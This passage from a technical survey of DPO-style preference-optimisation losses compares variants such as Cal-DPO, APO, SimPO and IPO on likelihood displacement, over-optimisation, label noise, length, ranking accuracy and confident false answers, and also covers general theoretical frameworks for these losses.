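Cho and colleagues warn that the likelihood term can outweigh the preference term. They calculate that at β = 0.1 and α = 1, it pushes up the probability of the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. Their formula does not divide the likelihood term by response length, but Pang and colleagues' does, which makes the term 200 times weaker for a response of 200 tokens. At the start of training, the normalised term then contributes 0.005 to the gradient weight, while DPO contributes 0.05. The likelihood term becomes the larger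 of the two only when the margin passes about 29.

The term was not new. Zhao and colleagues had put it in SLiC-HF in May 2023 to hold the policy near the SFT model. They tried imitating either the dataset's summaries or the policy's own best-ranked ones, and it made little difference. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, arrived at the same term in January 2024 from a constraint that the policy stay close to the distribution of preferred translations:

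CPO loss = −log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)) − log π(y_w|x)

ORPO also includes an SFT term. The term was therefore first introduced for other reasons, and Pang and colleagues later supplied evidence that it matters for reasoning. Some developers of large models also adopted it.

### Cal-DPO

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each response's log-ratio its own target:

Cal-DPO loss = −log σ(ρ) + (r_w − 1/(2β))² + (r_l + 1/(2β))²

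The targets come from assuming that every preferred response has a true reward of ½ and every rejected one −½, so at β = 0.1 the log-ratios should be +5 and −5. Self-Play Preference Optimization had used the same rewards in May 2024, as Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *AIPO*.

Xiao and colleagues present their loss as DPO with one extra line of code, but the extra line does most of the work. At β = 0.1, the squared term initially pushes the preferred response up 20 times as strongly as the DPO term does. A little algebra turns the two squares into

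½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½(r_w + r_l)²

The first part is an IPO loss with twice the usual target. The second penalises any drift of the two log-ratios in the same direction, which pairwise losses ignore.

When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on UltraFeedback, the probability of preferred responses fell below its starting value under DPO and rose under Cal-DPO. DPO lowered GSM8K accuracy from 28.1% to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. CPO, which does not use Cal-DPO's targets, reached 33.1%, so most of the improvement over DPO did not require them.

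Xiao and colleagues also compared these losses on summarization and dialogue. GPT-4 judged the trained models' responses against the SFT model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses, and the table shows the average of the two win rates.

| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| DPO-Positive | 65.9 | 63.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 62.3 | 60.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5 | 69.1 |

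Here the likelihood term made the results worse. Imitating the preferred response probably helps less when it is only the better of two responses rather than a verified solution.

### Anchored Preference Optimization

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, question whether the preferred response should always become more likely. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and the dataset prefers an 8 to a 6, imitating the 8 would make the model worse. They estimate that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's preferred responses. They therefore propose two losses:

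APO-zero loss = −σ(βr_w) + σ(βr_l)

APO-down loss = σ(βr_w) − σ(βρ)

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It is the same as KTO on paired data with the reference point fixed at zero. APO-down lowers the likelihood of both responses, but lowers the rejected one more. Its two terms push the preferred response's likelihood in opposite directions. These pushes cancel at the start of training, but the downward push exceeds the upward one as the margin grows.

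D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on four sets of preference pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the largest gain among 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from other models | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| Two answers from Llama 3 | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
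| Llama 3's answer and a light revision by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
| Llama 3's answer and a separate one by GPT-4 Turbo | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

As predicted, APO-down did best where the preferred answers were mostly weaker than the model's own, and APO-zero did best where they were better. Plain SFT beat all three losses on the last set, with a gain of 2.45. Taking the best of 18 checkpoints makes unstable runs look better than they are. When results were averaged over checkpoints instead, APO-down beat APO-zero on Llama 3's own answers.

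The responses in the revised pairs had the most wording in common, yet these pairs gave the best result in the table, which counts against a simple rule that near-identical pairs are bad. The result would fit Pal and colleagues' diagnosis if such pairs harm DPO but not a loss that keeps the preferred response likely. The gap between DPO and APO-zero was indeed widest on these pairs, but it shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9 on a later version of the benchmark.

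### Why similar responses fall together

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even when models are trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
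| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

Geometry explains how this can happen. A language model has a vector for every token, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with a hidden vector representing the text so far. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose No is preferred to Never, and the vectors are (3, 1) for No, (4, 0) for Never and (−3, 1) for Yes. One step in the direction (−1, 1) then changes the score of No by −2, Never by −4 and Yes by +4. The margin of No over Never grows by 2, as the loss requires, but only Yes gains in score, because subtracting two similar vectors removes the meaning they share, which here is negation.

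For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's hidden vectors:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of each response. The derivation treats hidden vectors as if training could adjust them freely, so it needed testing. In training on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the preferred responses' probability fell more when scores were higher and rose when scores were low. Edit distance, the measure suggested in *Smaug*, did not predict the fall. IPO gave similar results to DPO, which suggests that changing the function applied to the margin does not help.

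### Filtering the data

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model write two responses to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as preferred. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Although the training was meant only to increase refusals, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

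Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Training with unmodified DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates further. The discarded pairs tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers. A developer can compute the scores in one pass over the data, but the method discards most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% still worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The experiment also did not consider helpfulness, so it is unclear whether the filtered models refuse too much. Razin and colleagues add that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models.

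The problem may grow as developers train models on their own output. Shen and colleagues found that the policy's own responses were more alike, and more probable, than responses from other models. They suspect that forcing such similar responses apart inflates the gradient and leads to longer, less informative responses. Their loss multiplies the reference model's gap between the two responses by 1 + α.

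### Unequal gradients

A different diagnosis became popular in 2025. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, call unequal gradients the root cause of DPO's weaknesses. In magnitude, the derivative of the loss with respect to the preferred response's probability is π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x) times the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, give the example of a preferred response with probability 0.10 and a rejected one with probability 0.02, where the derivative for the preferred response is one fifth as large. They conclude that DPO mostly teaches a model to avoid bad answers.

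This conclusion does not follow from the ratio alone. Training changes a model's probabilities indirectly, through its weights, and DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If a step raises the preferred response's log-probability by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.1, the preferred response's probability goes from 0.100 to 0.111 and the rejected one's from 0.020 to 0.018, so the preferred response's probability changes more. Ma and colleagues also assume that updates to different responses barely affect each other, which excludes the overlap that Razin and colleagues identified as the cause of displacement.

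The remedy may still be useful. AdaDPO replaces β on the preferred response with

β_w = β · [π(y_w|x) π_ref(y_l|x)] / [π(y_l|x) π_ref(y_w|x)]

and treats the ratio as a constant in each step. In practice Chen and colleagues normalise it for length and cap it at 2, so the preferred response gets at most twice its usual push. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each loss, which is a fairer test of the baseline than most. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of the 16. Its best result was 48.3% against DPO's 46.4%, while on Arena-Hard it scored 41.5% against 42.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

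Other designs limit what a policy can gain by suppressing the rejected response. Cho and colleagues replace that response's probability in the loss with the average of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Driving the policy's probability to zero then adds at most 0.69 to the margin, and any further gain must come from the preferred response. In single runs, this method scored 1.6 to 1.9 points above DPO on IFEval. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead adds a penalty on a response generated by the policy, one of the places the lost probability could go. Its abbreviation for the method, DPOP, was already the usual short name for DPO-Positive.

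Sun and colleagues apply the loss only to the weaker of the two scores, min(βr_w, −αβr_l), so that a high score for one response cannot make up for a low score for the other. They report 46.7% on their five mathematics benchmarks, 5.7 points above DPO. In that run they also replaced DPO's logistic function with a hinge. With the logistic function, the score was 44.5%, slightly below DPO-Positive's. Most of the 5.7 points come from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, of which the model trained with the new loss solved nine and the DPO model two.

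## Diagnostic experiments: whether the new losses cured the failures they were made for

A loss made to prevent overfitting should reduce overfitting, whether or not it raises the model's AlpacaEval score. Researchers can measure overfitting and other faults directly by tracking quality during training, flipping labels on purpose, counting tokens, or checking which response a model assigns higher probability. These experiments support some of the fixes, but several use small models from 2023, and some of the faults turned out to have little connection with response quality.

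### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a model's responses get worse while its training objective keeps improving. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it in DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries for one epoch, at seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. At this sample size, a single win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so trends across runs are more reliable than the result of any one run.

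With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When β was low, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and deteriorated almost at once. The results fit a curve that earlier researchers had found for RLHF, in which quality varies as d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the formula is not well established. The resemblance still suggests that a separate reward model does not prevent this kind of decline in RLHF.

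IPO resisted over-optimisation better than DPO. It stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. The smaller distance is unsurprising because β = 0.1 gives IPO a target margin of 10 in this version of the loss, and gives DPO no finite target when all labels agree. The flatter win rate is better evidence of IPO's resistance. IPO's designers had argued that β loses its influence on DPO if training runs to completion, but this extreme failure did not appear. In these runs, β clearly affected how far DPO moved from the reference model, presumably because one epoch was too short to approach the optimum in their argument.

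SLiC makes the result harder to interpret. Its hinge also stops pushing a pair apart once βρ reaches 1, yet SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO. A stopping point for each pair was evidently not enough to prevent over-optimisation. Unlike SLiC, IPO reduces a margin when training on other pairs has made it too large, which may explain the difference.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the shared decline to responses that nobody compared. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, one annotator prefers A, another prefers B, and nobody has judged C. Because DPO, IPO and SLiC depend only on the margin, each assigns the same loss to a policy that gives A and B 50% each as to one that gives them 0.5% each and C 99%. When they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair, each loss moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, though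 the amounts varied between repeated runs.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit on both DPO and IPO in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. If the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, then under mild assumptions, a policy trained with either loss can only get closer to the ideal on the weak prompts by getting worse on the strong ones. The margin is zero when the policy equals the reference model, and a zero margin almost never minimises either loss, so training moves the policy away from the reference model even on prompts where it needs no change. IPO's target limits this movement but does not prevent it.

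Replications on newer models are incomplete. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data, but only for DPO and SLiC. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 runs with models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, IPO held the margin near its target, which confirms the mechanism but doesn't show that it preserves quality.

### Label noise

A good test of whether a new loss handles label noise needs three runs: DPO on correct labels, DPO on the same data with a known share of labels flipped, and the new loss on the flipped data. Chowdhury and colleagues used this design in their film-review experiment, where robust DPO was the entire loss.

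The test by Kim and colleagues on Phi-3 mini, a newer model with about 3 billion parameters, simulates noise differently. They took a reward model's preference probabilities as the truth and mixed each one with its opposite. With a noise level α, a true probability q becomes

q(1 − α) + (1 − q)α

At α = 0.3, a 90% preference becomes 66%. The policy then trains on a weaker preference for the better response, whereas a flipped label would train it to prefer the worse one. The average signal is the same for both methods, but training on probabilities is less erratic, so this is probably a gentler test than random flips. At α = 0.6, the 90% preference becomes 42%, and the data favour the worse response.

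In that experiment, DPO did only slightly worse than the rival losses when α was 0.3. The evidence for Robust DPO's full recovery therefore comes from its designers' own experiments. Kim and colleagues also doubt that noise in practice has one known rate, because people judge subjectively and change their minds, and model judges make their own errors. A loss that corrects random flips may do little to correct a judge's consistent preference for confident-sounding answers.

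### Response length

R-DPO passed the simplest test by keeping its answers close to the SFT model's length. But Rafailov and colleagues found that controlling length did not stop quality from falling on Pythia 2.8B. R-DPO achieved higher win rates after a correction for length, but it also over-optimised, perhaps more than DPO, and scored below DPO when the KL constraint was weak. Length was therefore not the only thing DPO was exploiting.

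They also measured how much of the variation in responses' log-ratios could be explained by length. Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and more when β was high. They hypothesize that a policy relies on simple features of the data when it has little capacity or when a high β keeps it close to the reference model. If so, experiments on small models exaggerate the length problem that developers of larger models face.

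Meng and colleagues tested SimPO's length normalisation by grouping UltraFeedback pairs by the difference in length between the two responses. Without normalisation, the trained model scored the preferred response below the rejected one when the preferred response was shorter. With normalisation, the preferred response scored higher at every length difference. In most cases, normalisation also shortened the generated responses, by up to 25%. CPO, which does not normalise, produced responses about 50% longer than SimPO's.

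These comparisons show that normalisation repairs a problem in losses without a reference model, but not that SimPO produces shorter responses than DPO. Its responses were longer for three of the four models in the main experiment. On the later Gemma 2 9B model, SimPO raised the average length from 1,571 to 1,833. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, responses averaged 1,899 before preference training, slightly more than after either DPO or SimPO, so DPO had caused no growth in length that needed repair. Meng and colleagues warn against inferring output length from the correlation between length and likelihood, which is stronger for DPO even though its responses are not longer than SimPO's.

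None of these experiments matched R-DPO, SimPO and DPO on quality and then compared their lengths. The closest is Park and colleagues' comparison at equal length, where R-DPO beat DPO with a high β.

### Ranking

A model's ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that widely used open models have accuracies below 60% on most common datasets. The table gives its results on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions with human preferences. The last column is the median accuracy, over a range of β, that the models would reach if training found the exact optimum with the true preference probabilities.

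| Model | Total log-probability | Average per token | Ideal, average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 97% |

The last two models were trained with RLHF and did no better than the two trained with DPO, so poor ranking is not unique to DPO. The paper still attributes the gap mainly to DPO's objective.

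DPO corrects few ranking errors because correcting one can require a very low loss. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability that is higher than the chosen response's by c. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the margin exceeds c, so the loss on that pair must fall below −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1 and c = 10, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.313. At c = 50, which is only 0.25 per token over 200 tokens, it must fall to 0.007. In a Pythia 2.8B run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss was lowest. IPO has a similar limitation. With τ = 0.1, its target margin is 5, so a policy that hits the target exactly will still misrank any pair with c above 5.

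SimPO did change the ranking, because it trains the average log-probability directly. Meng and colleagues found that its score agreed with held-out labels more often than DPO's did.

But better ranking did not reliably bring better responses, as the tests of SimPO's γ had already suggested. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the test loss kept improving. Rafailov and colleagues measured accuracy by DPO's own score instead, and found no relationship with win rate among models of the same size. SimPO fixed the fault its designers had diagnosed, but that fault probably does not explain most of the difference in quality.

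### Falling likelihood

Several losses kept preferred responses likely, including DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and DPO with an added likelihood term. Rafailov and colleagues question whether a drop in the likelihood of preferred responses is a fault. Developers often run SFT on these responses before DPO, so the responses resemble the reference model's own output. Averaged over such output, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference model, so some drop is unavoidable. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs, the win rate first rose as preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after their likelihood had dropped further.

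Mathematics may be different, but the evidence there is also mixed. On Meng and colleagues' Mistral Base model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 28.1% to 42.2% with ORPO and fell with DPO. They suggest that ORPO's SFT term protected its accuracy, but accuracy also fell to 4.8% with RRHF, which has an SFT term, and rose to 38.5% with KTO, which doesn't. On Mistral Instruct, ORPO scored 36.9%, below DPO's 40.3%.

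### SimPO without a reference model

SimPO's designers warned that a policy without a KL penalty could reach a low loss while its text degenerates. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, examined this risk by asking which reinforcement-learning objective SimPO corresponds to. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

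maximise the average of r(x, y) + α · entropy of π

The best policy is then proportional to exp(r/α), with no reference model in the formula. The same steps that produce DPO now give

loss = −log σ(α log π(y_w|x) − α log π(y_l|x))

This is SimPO without length normalisation or γ, both of which they add by hand.

They then tried the entropy objective in online training, the online counterpart of SimPO, where the policy generates fresh responses and a reward model scores them. They used Pythia models of three sizes, the Reddit summaries and six strengths of the entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every model over-optimised, although training with a KL penalty was stable at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on SFT, but it did equally well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat SFT, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model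 was stable at 10⁻⁷. This odd pattern across sizes may reflect chance, since they ran each setting once.

The entropy bonus grows as a response becomes less probable, so it can reward a policy for drifting into strange text, whereas a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and limits the drift. To test whether this caused the collapse, Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus. That prevented the collapse in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so the bonus is at most part of the cause.

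They also trained Pythia 1B with ordinary offline SimPO. The model over-optimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO. This happened at every γ from 0 to 2, and larger values made it worse. The model did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Meng and colleagues had trained Llama 3 8B Instruct successfully at 10⁻⁶, so the safe rate depends on the model and the task. SimPO drops the reference model, but the policy still has to be kept from over-optimising, and that now depends on a learning rate the developer has to find by trial.

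### Confident false answers

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) examines confident factual errors, a harm that none of the early variants targeted. The study asked base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions, and counted an error as confident if the answer's tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Across five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the base models made 38 to 104 confident errors and the post-trained ones made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Chat formatting explains some of this increase, but in a separate test on three model families, post-trained models without it still made 4 to 14 times as many as their base models.

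These models went through several stages of post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the preference loss. In a more specific experiment, Huang and colleagues continued DPO on a Mistral 7B Instruct model for ten epochs and compared it with a version of DPO that replaces βρ in the loss with min(βρ, M). The ceiling M is at most 3.8, and lower when the reference model is uncertain. A pair whose βρ exceeds M has no further effect on the policy.

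| Epochs | DPO, accuracy | DPO, confident errors | With ceiling, accuracy | With ceiling, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 47.5% | 1,612 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 |

The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, and one epoch of DPO hardly changed that number. The damage came from repeated epochs, which fits IPO's original argument about margins that grow without limit. Qwen3 8B showed no runaway growth in the gap between its two most likely tokens, so the effect is not universal. The main experiments compare the ceiling with DPO rather than with IPO, whose squared loss would also restrain the margin.

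Huang and colleagues also report a SimPO model with 1,687 confident errors and 45.4% accuracy, and they take this as confirmation that a reference model stabilises training. The error count is only 3% higher than DPO's after one epoch, so the lower accuracy is the stronger evidence.

### Failure by failure

| Failure | Loss | Direct test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | IPO | Win rate against KL divergence, Pythia 1B to 6.9B | Less than DPO; little or none at 6.9B |
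| Over-optimisation | SLiC | Same runs | About as much as DPO |
| Over-optimisation | SimPO | Pythia 1B at two learning rates | Severe at the higher rate, much less at the lower |
| Wrong labels | Robust DPO | 40% of labels flipped, GPT-2 Large | Full recovery |
| Wrong labels | Conservative DPO, IPO | Same runs | Worse than DPO |
| Wrong labels | KTO | None found | Unknown |
| Growing length | R-DPO | Response length, Pythia 2.8B | Close to the SFT model |
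| Growing length | SimPO | Response length, four models | Longer than DPO on three |
| Misranked pairs | SimPO | Agreement of scores with held-out labels | Better than DPO |
| Misranked pairs | IPO | None found | Algebra predicts that many errors remain |
| Falling likelihood | DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO, added likelihood term | Probability of preferred responses | Rose where DPO's fell |
| Rejected responses gaining likelihood in SFT | ORPO | Log-probabilities, Mistral 7B | No fall at the best-scoring λ |
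| Confident false answers | DPO with a ceiling | Ten epochs, Mistral 7B | 35% fewer than DPO after eight epochs |
| Confident false answers | IPO | None found | Unknown |

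## Theory: what general frameworks say the variants share

DPO, IPO and SLiC all over-optimised to some degree in Rafailov and colleagues' runs. This is less surprising given that their losses share the formula f(βρ) and differ only in f. Researchers use general frameworks built on such formulas to compare variants and sometimes to generate new ones. Theorists have also found faults that remain whatever the choice of f, because they come from how a policy scores responses, which policies a model can express, or which responses annotators happened to compare.

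### One formula for DPO, IPO and SLiC

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat preference training as classification, where the classifier should give the preferred of two responses the higher score. Counting its mistakes gives a step function with no useful gradient, so statisticians have long used a curve that approximates the step instead. Any such curve f gives a preference loss f(βρ). The logistic curve gives DPO, the squared curve gives IPO and the hinge gives SLiC.

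Tang and colleagues require the loss function f to be convex and to slope downward at zero, so that training starts by widening the margin. They prove that the argument behind DPO holds for every such f. The policy that minimises the loss is the best KL-regularised policy for whichever reward function minimises a loss built from the same f. ΨPO, the earlier framework behind IPO, varies a different function, the one applied to the win probability in its objective.

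The table compares the three curves. "Push" is the force widening the margin, relative to its size when the margin is zero. A negative push narrows the margin.

| βρ | DPO loss | IPO loss | Hinge loss | DPO push | IPO push | Hinge push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 9 | 3 | 1.76 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
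| 2 | 0.127 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 9 | 0 | 0.04 | −3 | 0 |

Every pair starts at βρ = 0, so the first training step points in the same direction for all three losses and differs only in size. A Taylor expansion shows what happens just after that:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)(βρ)²

The linear term widens the margin, and the squared term pulls it back towards zero. For DPO the expansion is 0.693 − βρ/2 + (βρ)²/8, and for IPO it is exactly 1 − 2βρ + (βρ)². Apart from a constant and an overall scale, DPO's expansion is IPO's loss with half the β. The expansion is of little use for the hinge, which has no squared term at zero because it is a straight line until βρ reaches 1. The hinge limits the margin only by becoming flat beyond that point.

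The loss curves differ in their tails, where only DPO keeps widening the margin. The hinge and squared losses therefore keep the policy closer to the reference model at the same β.

All three restrain the policy somewhat differently from RLHF. The squared term in the expansion penalises large margins on responses in the dataset. The gradient of RLHF's KL penalty has the same form as that term's gradient, but it averages over responses generated by the policy. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference model on the dataset but drift from it on other responses. On a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found that the squared term and the KL divergence moved together when β was large but not when it was small.

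### Whether the formula led to better losses

The classification literature contained three curves that nobody had yet used for preferences, and Tang and colleagues tried them all. They were the exponential e^(−z), the truncated square max(0, 1 − z)² and the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^z)², with z = βρ. (The Savage loss is not actually convex. It is the square of KTO's curve for desirable responses, and it also flattens out on badly misranked pairs.)

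They trained summarisation models with all six losses over a wide range of β, and treated the judgments of an 11-billion-parameter preference model as ground truth. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and it peaked at similar levels and similar divergences. In a second test, PaLM 2, a Google language model, compared summaries of 2,000 texts. The losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

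The framework produced new losses that worked, but none was clearly better. It was more useful for predicting how the best β differs between losses. The squared and truncated squared losses did best with β around 1 and most of the others with β around 10, as one would expect if the first two restrain the policy more. The tails of the losses explain this difference better than the expansion around zero does. At zero, the exponential loss has the same curvature relative to its slope as the squared loss, but in the experiments it restrained the policy about as weakly as the logistic loss. Lu and colleagues' automated search later explored the same family of losses.

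### Frameworks that sort losses by component

Other frameworks vary more than f. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, 2024) presents f-DPO, which replaces DPO's KL penalty with other measures of distance between two distributions. This replaces the logarithm in the log-ratio with a different increasing function. The aim was a better balance between alignment and varied output. Hu and colleagues interpret the results as showing that DPO's own KL penalty still gave the best alignment.

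*RainbowPO* divides a loss into seven components: length normalisation, the function of the margin, a required lead, the reference model, contextual scaling, rejection sampling and an SFT term. Contextual scaling multiplies the margin by a factor that is small when the reference model spread its probability over many possible continuations of the text. Rejection sampling changes the data, keeping generated responses more often if a reward model scores them highly. Zhao and colleagues map DPO and nine variants to these components, and seven of the nine change only one or two. The mapping involves some judgement. It lists a reference model for SLiC-HF, although the ranking term has none, and lists no required lead for IPO, although Zhao and colleagues write in the same paper that it has one.

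They then tested the components on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points, averaged over the raw and length-controlled rates from two judges.

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.8 | |
| Blended reference model | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Contextual scaling | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.1 | −0.9 |
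| Required lead | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Squared function, as in IPO | −1.7 | Not tested |
| SFT term | Not tested | −2.3 |

(The paper reports −1.2 for the squared function, but its four values average −1.7.) With GPT-4 as judge, the standard error was about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates and 1.5 for raw ones, so several of these effects may be noise.

Zhao and colleagues combined length normalisation, the blended reference model and contextual scaling. After three epochs, the combined loss reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, against 48.4% for SimPO and 43.7% for DPO, both with further tuning. After one epoch, it was about level with SimPO (48.1% against 48.0%). About one point of the final score came from adjusting the learning-rate warm-up, which is not part of the loss.

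The framework helped produce a strong loss, but it could not predict which parts would work together. Contextual scaling lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.7 points when added to plain DPO, but raised it by 3.1 points when added last to the combined loss. Rejection sampling helped slightly on its own but hurt when combined with length normalisation. Zhao and colleagues say they cannot explain these interactions. They also tested only one model on one benchmark, and seem to have chosen their settings on that benchmark.

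Raheja and Pochhi (2026) sort methods by preference model, regularisation and data, and make the bolder claim that their scheme is predictive, meaning that known failures follow from particular combinations of these choices. But they test no new loss, and some of their explanations are inconsistent. In their introduction, they attribute mode collapse, in which a policy's responses lose their variety, to a KL penalty that is too strong, but in their table of failures they attribute it to weak regularisation and recommend a stronger penalty. They also recommend IPO against likelihood displacement, although Razin and colleagues had found that IPO behaved much like DPO in this respect. They present the whole field as special cases of ΨPO, but the formula they print is Tang and colleagues' f(βρ), which cannot express KTO or SimPO.

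The part about data is more useful and draws on a theorem about coverage, the extent to which a dataset includes the responses a policy might generate. To reach the best policy, DPO and IPO need data that cover the responses of every policy they could produce, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's responses. The theorem applies to a class of losses, so a designer can't avoid this requirement by changing f.

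### Two faults of the wider family

The trade-off that Hu and colleagues proved for DPO and IPO, in which a policy improves on the reference model's weak prompts only by getting worse on its ideal ones, affects any loss of the form

ψ(μ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − μ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

where μ is any increasing function and ψ any smooth function with a single valley. This covers Tang and colleagues' family, apart from technicalities such as the hinge's kink, and f-DPO as well. KTO, SimPO and ORPO lie outside the family, so the proof says nothing about them.

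The second fault appears as β shrinks and the reference model loses its influence. Hu and colleagues want the policy to approach one that mirrors human preferences, so that a response people prefer two to one is generated twice as often as the alternative. They set up three responses with ideal probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With β close to zero, DPO and IPO put almost all the probability on the first response, and they prove that no loss in the family reaches the ideal.

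RLHF without a KL penalty behaves the same way, since its best policy always produces the response with the highest reward. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. There is no reason to give the second-best answer to a mathematics problem 30% of the time, but there may be when the question is one on which people reasonably differ.

One of their two proposed replacements is

loss = −log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) − λ · (average of log π(y|x) over the reference model's responses)

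If the reference model is already ideal on a prompt, both terms are at their minimum there, so the loss does not push the policy to change. Hu and colleagues present the loss as a new approach that does not use DPO's derivation, but it is close to CPO with β set to 1 and the reference model's responses replacing the preferred ones in the imitation term. In tests with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones, and models trained with either new loss had higher win rates than those trained with DPO or IPO. The important change was removing the reference model from the margin, which no choice of ψ or μ would do.

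### A policy class that is too small

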